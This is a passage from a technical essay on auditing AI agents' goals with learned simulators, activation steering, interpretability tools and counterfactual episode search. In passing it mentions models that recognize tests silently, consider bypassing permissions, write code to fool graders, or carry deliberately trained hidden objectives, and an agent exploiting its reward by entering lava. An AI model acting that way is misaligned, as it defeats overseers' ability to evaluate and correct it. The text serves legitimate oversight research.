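In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues instead model the activations of a real network. They ran web documents through two Llama language models and collected a billion activations from the middle layer. Each activation is a list of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers that represents one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. They then trained diffusion models to generate new activations of the same kind.

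As with the video simulators, training mixes real data with noise, here an activation *z*₀ and random noise ε in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *t*ε.

The network predicts the difference ε − *z*₀, the direction from the real activation to the noise, rather than the clean data. To generate an activation, it takes small steps in the opposite direction.

People can't judge whether a list of 4,096 numbers is realistic by looking at it, so the researchers measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of samples. For the smaller Llama model, 50,000 generated activations were 0.53 from real ones, while two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart. Reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for breaking activations into simpler features, were 1.99 from real activations. The researchers also plotted samples along the two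 directions in which activations vary most, and real and generated samples became hard to tell apart after about 20 denoising steps.

Those tests covered only the activations themselves. To measure the effect on the language model, the researchers added noise to real activations, removed it with the diffusion model and put the results back into the larger Llama model. This increased the Llama model's error in predicting text by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

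The main application was *steering*, or changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Adding a large vector often makes the text repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues mixed the altered activation half and half with noise, then denoised it in 20 steps. This made it more like the activations the language model normally produces, while keeping much of the intended change. At the same level of fluency, the steered text expressed the intended trait more strongly than it did without denoising.

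This model can't yet supply the internal states for a counterfactual episode. It treats each token separately and takes no description of the situation as input, so an auditor can't use it to generate the activations an agent would have on seeing a moved coin. The researchers also suggest using the diffusion model to flag unusual activations, which would suit an audit better. That might reveal when a simulated observation has put the agent into an off-distribution state.

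### Altered activations and hidden pathways

Suppose an auditor finds a direction in an agent's activations that seems to represent the coin. When the auditor adds this direction to the activations, the agent turns around. To conclude from this that the agent pursues coins when it notices them, the auditor must assume that the altered activations affect the agent as natural ones would.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of altering activations often push them outside their natural range. Even combining two natural activations can do this. If natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, about 1.41*r* from the origin.

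Such a divergence is harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, then adding any *v* with *Wv* = 0 does not change the result, since *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it produces behaviour through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

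They give an example small enough to check by hand. Inputs of class A produce the activations [1, 0, 1, 0] or [0, 1, 1, 0], and inputs of class B produce [0, 0, 1, 0] or [0, 0, 1, 1]. Three units take these four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, as input, and the network outputs "A" if any unit is active. The third unit is active only if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄ is above zero, which is false for all four activations that the inputs produce. Class A inputs therefore always lead to the output "A" by activating one of the other two units.

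To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. The first B activation becomes [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5]. The sum for the third unit, which no natural input activates, is now 0.5, and only this makes the network answer "A". The other B activation becomes [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5], and the first unit produces the same answer, as it might for a real A input. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell these two cases apart.

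A divergence may also have no visible effect in one context but change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues reduce the risk with an extra training term that pulls altered activations towards the average of natural ones with the same meaning. In a synthetic test, this cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

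In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. The intuition is that prompts can be listed one by one while activations vary continuously, so prompts can produce only isolated points in the activation space. Adding a vector to one of these points almost never lands on another. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. It covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. Even a vector designed to match another prompt at one token fails to match at the next.

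The theorem is weaker evidence against steering than it may seem, because it rules out only exact matches. It would also apply to a change too small to affect any output. The same counting argument covers samples from a diffusion model, however realistic they are. An auditor needs to know whether some situation would put the agent into a *similar* state with the same consequences, but Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work.

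The researchers also tested how closely prompts can reproduce steered activations. On three small language models, they used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every possible token at each position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but failed at the first token for every steered one. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which did not produce the steered behaviour. The researchers then tried prompts containing up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, which can stop a model from refusing, as steering does. The activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. These tests can't rule out that some other prompt comes close, but they show that the same outward behaviour can have different internal causes.

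An auditor therefore needs to know which altered activations produce an answer through a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests ways of detecting this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't affect normal behaviour. Liu and Chen then altered activations to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Switching the pathways off showed which successful changes had depended on them.

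They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success through a hidden pathway than to a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an altered activation is from natural ones scored only 0.21 to 0.46, so successes through hidden pathways tended to be *closer* to natural activations than genuine successes were. This is a problem for any method that treats realistic activations as safe, including denoising with a diffusion model.

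Liu and Chen's own detector examines what happens later in the network. It reruns the computation while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much support for the answer disappears. If *L* is the model's preference for the new answer over the old one, *L*_c is the same preference with the neurons restricted, and *m* is the typical size of the preference in natural runs, the score is

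max(0, *L* − *L*_c) / *m*.

For example, if the preference falls from 4 to 1 and its typical size is 3, the score is 1. The detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, its AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar natural ones improved some of these results, but on one model's pronoun task no detector reliably did better than chance.

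In unmodified models, the detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. This is only weak evidence against unnatural combinations, because it caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that type. The risk is greater when a program searches for the intervention. On the pronoun task, researchers optimized a direction in a model with planted pathways that a neuron-by-neuron check could detect, and 81–100% of the successes relied mainly on those pathways. An auditor who optimizes an agent's activations to make it reveal a goal may likewise find a pathway that no observation would activate.

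### CHIVE: can reading activations predict a counterfactual?

Reading activations without changing them avoids this problem. It could also save auditors work if the activations showed how the agent would behave in a situation nobody had tried. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested this on ordinary language-model behaviour.

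The first step was to build CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behaviours and investigates their causes. It samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A language model looks for something unexpected in the responses. An investigating agent then edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs, usually over 5 to 15 experiments. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

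In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). It got the range of the function's output wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the script unchanged.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed the rate by 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had considered those edits worth testing. The researchers did not use the explanations as ground truth, because an explanation could be partly wrong.

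A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools for reading the target model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of each activation. A sparse autoencoder lists the active features, with a short label for each. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUROC scores were:

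| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. The result was the same for a second target model and for a model that reasons before answering, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

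The predictors used the tools, but the readings misled them about as often as they helped. For the randomNum error, the natural-language autoencoder described a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals without knowing the streamer's name, and it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

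The readings generally described the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, which were usually both visible in the conversation already, but almost never connected the two. The autoencoder's output explicitly gave the cause in three of the 479 claims where the edit mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models became much better at it. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well, so there was no sign that a model could use private knowledge of its internal state.

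These results don't necessarily conflict with Chung and colleagues' finding that MuZero's plans more than doubled the accuracy of predictions. A MuZero plan is an explicit list of moves, and the predictor learned to interpret it from 50,000 examples. CHIVE's predictors had to interpret readings of ordinary activations without such training. They also had to predict what would have happened if the prompt had been different, whereas a plan indicates what an agent will do next.

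It is unclear how far the result extends to goal audits. CHIVE selects behaviours with clear causes that a prompt edit can isolate, and many are simple mistakes or odd choices in a story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest in their blog post about the study that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find objectives and secrets that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Such training often leaves a concept in the activations that has no source in the prompt, which gives the auditor something to look for. A goal that develops during ordinary training may not leave such an obvious trace.

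The predictors also had read-only access. If they had been able to alter the prompt or the activations, they could have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting its result. An auditor who can run the agent in a simulator can do this. Activation readings matter more when no clean experiment exists, such as when an auditor suspects that an agent recognized a test but never mentioned it. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable in such cases, but would treat any causal claim based on them as only suggestive. For example, if a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions, that is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it considered this illegitimate.

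## Searching the simulator for revealing episodes

A learned simulator can generate any number of episodes, but an auditor will learn little from most of them. Even simple events can be rare when nothing steers the simulation. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, fed random actions into a learned simulator of an apple-collecting game. The player ate an apple in only about 10 of the 500 resulting episodes. Episodes in which two possible goals would lead the agent to act differently may be much rarer than that.

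The auditor can instead search for revealing episodes with an optimizer, which scores a candidate episode by how much the auditor would learn from it, then changes the episode to raise the score. Neural simulators suit this because the optimizer can calculate how a small change to the opening scene or to an action would affect the score. The auditor has to decide what to score and how far an episode may stray from the simulator's training data.

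### ReQueST: choosing what to ask a person

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, which learns the objectives of a person rather than an agent. The person watches simulated episodes and labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns to predict the labels, and a new agent then plans its actions to earn the predicted reward. ReQueST searches for the episodes whose labels would most improve the reward model.

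ReQueST starts with recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and trains a generative model on them. The model gives a trajectory τ the likelihood

*p*(τ) ∝ *p*(*s*₀) · ∏ₜ *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The first factor is the plausibility of the starting state, and the others are the plausibility of each step given the action. No factor covers the choice of action, so strange behaviour does not lower the product as long as its consequences are realistic.

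Ideally, the score would be the improvement in the final agent's performance once the person had labelled the episode. That is too expensive to compute, so Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and generate separate episodes for each:

- *Uncertainty*: how much several reward models, trained from different random starting weights, disagree about the episode.
- *High predicted reward*: this exposes mistakes in the reward model that an agent would exploit.
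- *Low predicted reward*: this produces unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data.
- *Novelty*: how far the episode is from those the person has already labelled.

If *J*(τ) is one of these scores, the optimizer looks for the trajectory that maximizes

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ).

The number λ sets how much informativeness the optimizer will give up for realism.

The best-known result comes from a navigation task on a square map, where the agent must reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The agent starts in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right, close to the trap, during the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines, whose queries were limited to episodes from the training environment, detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

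ReQueST's navigation result is weaker evidence for searching learned simulators than it sounds. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, so the search could propose a jump straight into the trap. The researchers also wrote the movement rule by hand, and a program supplied the labels. When the starting position was the same in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

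Car Racing, a video game seen from above, was a fairer test because the simulator was learned and the queries lasted 50 steps. The agent drove better with optimized queries than with random episodes from the same simulator. The low-reward queries, in which the car left the road as fast as possible, helped most. The novelty queries showed the car standing still, which was unusual in the training data but not informative.

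### How realistic should a revealing episode be?

The best value of λ differed between the two tasks. In navigation, Reddy and colleagues compared λ = 0 with a setting they call λ = ∞, in which every step must follow the movement rule. Only λ = 0 worked, as they intended when they designed the task. A single realistic step covers at most a hundredth of the map's width, so it could not reach the trap.

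In Car Racing, λ = ∞ worked best. The test races resembled the training races, so searching for strange scenes had little benefit, and unrealistic videos were hard to interpret. Even with a large finite λ, the episodes were incomprehensible until the researchers started each one from a real frame. In a third task, recognizing handwritten digits, an intermediate λ worked best.

The right λ therefore depends on how far the situations that matter are from the recorded data. This makes λ hard to set for a goal audit. A simulator trained on ordinary CoinRun levels gives a low likelihood to a coin in the middle of a level, so a high λ would steer the search away from the one change the auditor needs. A low λ would allow that change, but it would also allow levels that make no sense and any simulator errors that happen to raise *J*. The auditor could exempt the deliberate change from the realism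 term, so that the coin could go anywhere while the terrain, the enemies and the effects of each action would still have to look like the recordings.

In the 2022 follow-up, Rahtz and colleagues favored realism by optimizing only the actions and letting the simulator determine everything else. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D arena in first person, which provided about 10 million frames for training the simulator. Scoring simulated clips took another 10 hours of work. Random actions produced 500 of the clips, and a search for high or low predicted reward produced 200.

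In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, which needed over 900 falls even in its best run. But the ReQueST agent was less capable, eating two of the three apples on average while the conventional agent ate all three. The experiment doesn't show how much the search contributed, because performance levelled off after about 250 scored clips from a mixture of random and optimized episodes.

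When the researchers removed every accident from the simulator's training data, the final agent was about as safe as before. People could mark an approach to the edge as bad without seeing a fall. Rahtz and colleagues point out that this requires some visible warning before the accident, and there would be none with a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor. Goal audits may often have such a warning, because people can see where an agent is heading before it gets there. The auditor could stop a CoinRun episode once the agent had clearly turned back for the coin, before the simulator had to predict what happens when the agent touches it.

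### Turning the search on an agent

ReQueST's rule could also select episodes for a goal audit, although this is an inference and Reddy and colleagues did not test it. In ReQueST, a person responds to each episode with labels. In an audit, the agent would respond by acting, and rival goals would take the place of rival reward models. If goal *i* gives the agent's next action the probabilities *p*ᵢ, and the auditor currently gives that goal the probability *w*ᵢ, the disagreement is

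*J* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ KL(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p̄*), where *p̄* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *J* equals the information the auditor can expect to gain about the goal from seeing the action. ReQueST's uncertainty score has the same form as *J*.

Take the earlier example in which the coin is behind the agent. An agent seeking the coin goes right with probability 0.1, and one seeking the wall does so with probability 0.9. If the two goals are equally likely, the average is 0.5 and

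*J* = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits,

out of a maximum of 1. On a training level the two predictions are the same, so *J* is 0.

Suppose this level has a log-likelihood of −12, and the optimizer also finds a bizarre level where a giant coin fills half the screen, with a *J* of 0.90 and a log-likelihood of −40. The bizarre level scores higher when λ = 0.01 (0.50 versus 0.41), but the ordinary-looking one scores higher when λ = 0.02 (0.29 versus 0.10).

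Unlike ReQueST, an audit could not let the optimizer choose the agent's actions, because those actions are the evidence. The optimizer could instead choose the opening scene, the instruction or the chance events, or it could steer the agent into an unusual position and then hand back control.

The auditor would also need to predict how an agent with each goal would behave, perhaps by training a policy to pursue that goal. These predictions could be wrong if the real agent is more or less competent than assumed. The search also would not reveal a goal that nobody had listed. To detect one, the auditor could look for episodes in which the agent's actual behaviour is improbable under every listed goal.

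The closest evidence that such a search would save effort comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for choosing the starting states from which an expert's demonstrations are likely to give the most information about the expert's reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environment instead. They calculate where the expert's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain, and pick that environment.

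One test used 100 random mazes that shared three goal squares of unknown value. The reward inferred from 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by the method was as useful for planning in the mazes as one inferred from 100 demonstrations that cycled through the mazes in turn. The method often selected mazes in which every goal was out of reach. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was worth more than another. An auditor could similarly remove the coin from a CoinRun level to see whether the agent still runs to the right.

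The benefit of choosing environments depends on which ones are available, and there was none when they all revealed the same information. Villin and colleagues also prove an error bound in which part of the error comes from aspects of the reward that none of the environments reveals. More demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce that part. If no level available to the auditor separates the coin from the wall, a better search won't show which one the agent is pursuing. The paper's experiments used small environments with exactly known rules and an expert that behaved optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, so they don't show how well the method would work with a learned simulator and a neural-network agent.

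### Searching for an agent's weaknesses

Rupprecht and colleagues did search for scenes that matter to trained neural networks, including the driving agent that ran over distracted pedestrians. Their generator compresses a game frame into a code of 100 numbers and reconstructs the frame from it. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

- The first is the error in each pixel, weighted by how strongly that pixel influences the agent's decision.
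- The second is the difference between the agent's outputs on the original frame and on the reconstruction.
- The third keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random code produces a plausible frame.

The search then adjusts a code to optimize a *target function*, with a penalty for moving too far from the normal distribution, the same compromise as in ReQueST. Optimizing the pixels directly, without the generator, gave meaningless images that still produced the desired output from the agent's network.

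Most of the target functions use the agent's action values, which estimate the future reward after each possible action. One finds scenes where even the best value is low, so there is no good way out. Another finds scenes where even the worst value is high, and a third finds scenes where the gap between best and worst is wide, so the choice matters. The auditor can also search for scenes that favour one particular action. When the researchers searched for scenes that made a driving agent brake, some of the results were empty roads, which exposed a habit of braking for no reason.

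In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The researchers searched for scenes that gave each action a high value. For every action, many of the results showed very low oxygen, even though going up was the only sensible move in those scenes. They suspected that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. When they ran it in the real game, suffocation was its main cause of death.

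The search found a real flaw, but the flaw doesn't reveal the agent's goal. An agent that wants to survive but doesn't understand the oxygen meter could die the same way as one that only wants to shoot enemies. Action values can also mislead an auditor about the goal, as the critic's estimates did in CoinRun.

To check whether the generator preserved what the agent needed to see, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play from reconstructed frames. The table gives average scores over 20 runs:

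| Frames the agent saw | Pong | Q\*bert | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 64 | 108 |
| From a plain autoencoder | −8 | 26 | 95 |
| With the weighted pixel loss only | 4 | 28 | 98 |
| From the full method | 14 | 31 | 109 |

The ball in Pong covers so few pixels that a plain autoencoder can omit it with almost no increase in its loss. Weighting the pixels restored part of the agent's score, and comparing the agent's outputs restored the rest. In Q\*bert, however, the agent lost half its score even with the full method, so an auditor could easily mistake a reconstruction error for a flaw in that agent.

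This test requires few resources, and an auditor could use it on any image simulator. But a good score shows only that the generator reproduces ordinary play, whereas the purpose of the search is to find frames unlike those in the recordings. The weighting also does little to make the generator accurately draw objects that the agent ignores, so an object's absence from the generated scenes is ambiguous.

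### What people learn from altered frames

Someone still has to interpret what a search finds. Olson and colleagues tested whether people without machine-learning expertise could do this. Their method looks for the smallest change to a frame that would make the agent choose a different action, so realism here means staying close to a real frame. On a six-point realism scale, people rated the altered frames 4.00 on average and real frames 4.97.

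These frames helped most people tell which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed, and 60% of them could also say that it could not see its own ship. Nobody had identified the specific flaw from videos of the agents playing. In the altered frames, the flawed agent's ship never moved, which suggested that the ship's position had no effect on the agent's choices.

Another group saw real frames instead. For each situation, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. Before seeing these frames, 63% of the group correctly identified the flawed agent. Afterwards 47% did, a drop that could be due to chance. The real frames often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. Generated frames can isolate one change, which may matter more to an auditor than perfect realism.

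Spotting a blind agent is easier than recognizing an agent's goal. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, came closer to a goal audit by training three Pac-Man agents on different rewards. One received the normal game score, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. For each agent, participants saw five situations and had to select the objects that mattered most to its strategy.

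People identified an average of 0.8 of the three strategies without altered frames, 1.18 with frames from Olson and colleagues' method, and 1.65 with frames from the new method. The altered frames didn't help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. The agent trained to stay alive lasted about nine times as long as the one trained on the game score, but scored less than half as many points. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game, since people often assume that surviving longer means scoring more.

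Many of the altered frames also failed to produce the intended action. In a separate test on the Pac-Man agents, frames from the new method produced it only 46–59% of the time, and those from the older method 20–28%. Participants nevertheless saw the intended action written above each altered frame. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the agent on every altered frame and discarding those that don't produce the intended action.

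### What a single frame leaves out

Even a frame that passes this check shows only one decision. A Pac-Man agent that turns left may be chasing a pill or avoiding a ghost, and its later moves would help distinguish the two. A single frame also doesn't show motion. The Pac-Man agents normally receive four consecutive frames, but Huber and colleagues tested each altered frame by copying it four times, so everything appeared to stand still.

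*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an alternative: a simulator that runs backwards to produce an earlier state that would have led the agent to take the action a user expected. Seeing such states made people significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused an agent to fail. But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of this general kind only in simplified settings, such as gridworlds and Atari games.

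Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, show people whole rollouts that start from unusual situations. They pause the agent partway through an episode, let a separate exploration policy move it somewhere new, and then return control to the agent. This ensures that the agent could physically reach every starting point, which generating a frame does not. The restriction would be too strict for CoinRun, where the agent can't move the coin.

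They tested this on an agent trained in one room of a four-room gridworld. Participants watched 10 rollouts, then picked which of three videos showed the same agent starting in another room, where it usually failed. Those who had watched ordinary rollouts were right 4% of the time, far below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because they had seen the agent only where it did well. Those who had watched rollouts from unusual situations were right 36% of the time, which is close to guessing, so the varied rollouts removed a false impression but didn't give people much understanding of the agent. Each group had only 10 participants. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed, and the rollouts made no significant difference.

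Full episodes can also reveal things no one would think to look for in a single frame. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft. They edited individual game states by hand and recorded how the critic's estimate of future reward changed. In 95.6% of tests, the estimate was highest when the scene contained a diamond and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. An auditor who saw only these results might conclude that the agent's goal was to collect diamonds whenever it could.

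The researchers also recorded 10,000 complete episodes. The agent collected a diamond in 35% of them, and 69% ended with the agent entering lava. Naderi and colleagues think it did this deliberately. The agent lost reward whenever its health fell, so starving would reduce its reward, whereas entering lava ended the episode without a penalty. In 99.2% of these cases, the agent was almost out of food, water or energy just before it entered the lava. When the researchers added a penalty for dying, the behaviour stopped.

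The penalty doesn't rule out accidents, since an agent that loses reward for dying also learns to be more careful near lava. The low supplies are better evidence, although they might just be typical late in an episode. An auditor could test this by refilling the agent's supplies shortly before it reached the lava. If the agent had been avoiding starvation, it should turn away, while a careless agent would fall in about as often as before.

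## How simulator errors become false findings about goals

An agent in a simulated episode responds to what the simulator shows it, so an error in the simulator can look like a fact about the agent. This can happen in four main ways. Small errors can accumulate until the episode barely resembles what would have happened in reality. The simulator can leave out the thing the agent is pursuing. The agent can meet a scene so strange that it acts from confusion. A program that searches for episodes that reveal the agent's goal can find the simulator's mistakes instead.

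### How small errors add up

Suppose at each step the simulator's probabilities for the next observation differ from the real ones by at most *e* in total variation. For example, if *e* is 1% and an event has a real probability of 30%, the simulator gives it between 29% and 31%. Under this bound, we can pair each simulated observation with a real one so that the two are identical with probability at least 1 − *e*.

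Now imagine running the agent in reality and in the simulator side by side, with the observations paired in this way and the same random numbers behind the agent's choices. While the two episodes are identical, the agent takes the same action in both, and the next observations match with probability at least 1 − *e*. The episodes therefore stay identical for *H* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)ᴴ. When they do, any event, such as the agent touching the coin, happens in both or in neither. This gives the bound

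|*P*_sim(event) − *P*_real(event)| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ.

If *e* is 1% and an episode lasts 50 steps, the simulated probability could be wrong by up to 39.5 percentage points. The limit is 9.6 points over 10 steps and 86.6 points over 200. *e* would have to be about 0.1% to keep the error below 5 points over 50 steps.

Learned simulators do drift in this way. In Yao and colleagues' CoinRun test, for example, terrain accuracy fell. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated maze episode in which, by step 17, the agent had entered a part of the maze that it never visited in reality. The predicted frames looked plausible, so nothing in them revealed the error.

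The bound is a worst case, because it treats every difference as one that could change the outcome. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound on the error in an agent's expected reward, which adds up the errors at each step, weighting each one by how much later rewards could depend on what happens there. The paper also proves that a simulator can be completely wrong about what comes next, with a total variation of 1, and still predict the value of every policy exactly. This could happen if it got only irrelevant details wrong. But an arbitrarily small error can also reverse the ranking of two actions that are almost equally good. An auditor should therefore count only the differences that could affect what the agent does, because counting every wrong pixel would make almost every generated frame an error.

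It is also hard to establish that *e* is small. For an environment with *D* states and *m* combinations of state and action, Zhu and colleagues show that the following number of real samples per combination is enough to estimate every transition to within *e*, with confidence 1 − α:

*n* = [*D* ln 2 + ln(4*m*/α)] / (2*e*²).

In a gridworld with 100 squares and four actions, a learned simulator needs about 400,000 samples of each action in each square to reach 1% accuracy with 95% confidence. An auditor needs fewer, because many squares may never matter, but a CoinRun screen has vastly more than 100 possible states. In practice, auditors measure average error on recorded episodes, which may be much lower than the error on a level with the coin moved.

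### When the simulator leaves out the coin

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a simulator on 200 simulated control tasks and games and sorted its failures by where they arise. One type occurs before the simulator predicts anything. The encoder compresses an unfamiliar scene into the closest match from its training data, and the decoder then draws that instead. For example, given a maze with a new layout, the simulator may show the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.

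The same thing could happen to a moved coin. If every coin in the recordings lay against the right-hand wall, the simulator might erase a coin placed elsewhere or redraw it by the wall. An agent that wanted the coin would then run right, and an auditor who had looked only at the edited frame would conclude that the agent had ignored the coin. Auditors should inspect the frames the agent actually received.

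Image quality can drop sharply on unfamiliar scenes. On ten tasks from its training data, Hansen and Wang's encoder and decoder reproduced images with a signal-to-noise ratio of 38.3 decibels. On ten new tasks the ratio was 17.3, which means a squared error more than 100 times as large. It recovered to 38.0 after further training that included 50 episodes from each new task. A general-purpose image encoder scored about 36.5 on both sets without such training, so it may be a better choice for an auditor who wants to edit scenes. But even a high score doesn't guarantee that an object as small as a coin will appear in the reconstructed image, as the Pong reconstructions showed.

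Earlier, five rightward runs with the coin behind the agent favoured the wall goal by 59,049 to 1, assuming a perfect simulator. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that the agent can't recognize the simulated coin, in which case it always goes right, whatever its goal.

If each episode independently has a 20% chance of a fault that makes the agent go right whatever its goal, a coin-seeking agent goes right with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, and a wall-seeking agent with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. If a single fault affects all five episodes instead, there is a 20% chance that all five are uninformative and an 80% chance that the original calculation applies.

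| | Probability of five rightward runs, coin goal | Probability of five rightward runs, wall goal | Odds for the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator | 0.00001 | 0.590 | 59,049 to 1 |
| Fault drawn afresh each time | 0.00172 | 0.659 | about 383 to 1 |
| One fault shared by all five | 0.20001 | 0.672 | about 3.4 to 1 |

With separate faults, each extra rightward run still multiplies the odds that the agent seeks the wall by about 3.3, so the auditor can compensate for the errors by running more episodes. More episodes can't compensate for a shared fault, because a coin-seeker would run right every time in at least 20% of cases, however long the series. The odds can therefore never exceed 5 to 1. They fall as the unbroken series gets longer, to 2.4 to 1 after 10 runs and 1.5 to 1 after 20. A wall-seeker that sometimes makes mistakes should have gone left by then, so an unbroken series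 increasingly suggests that something is wrong with the simulation.

In this example, a single leftward run would prove that the coin was recognizable, so the original calculation would apply.

A shared fault is the more realistic assumption when one trained network draws every episode. If its training data never included a coin in the middle of a level, it will probably make the same mistake each time. If the auditor added a second simulator whose faults were independent of the first's, five rightward runs in each would raise the odds to about 11:1. But two simulators trained on the same recordings have the same gaps in their data. Reducing the chance of a fault is more effective, since lowering it from 20% to 1% raises the maximum odds from 5:1 to 100:1.

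### Confusion that looks like a goal

Even a simulator that draws the coin correctly may produce other images unlike anything the agent has seen. Hansen and Wang describe a simulated game of Pong in which the ball jumps back into play after a point. In Sokoban, shrinking the simulator made boxes pass through walls, and the Veo robot simulator once made an object appear from nowhere. The agent's training doesn't determine how it should respond to such events.

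One bad observation can affect behaviour long after it has passed. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, blanked the screen at random moments while a trained agent played Pong. The agent's score fell from 21 to 15. It recovered from most of the blackouts within a few moves, and only two caused the entire drop in score. After one of these, about 60 steps passed before the agent lost the point. An auditor who looked only at the moment the agent missed the ball would have seen a normal screen and an agent that apparently did not care about scoring.

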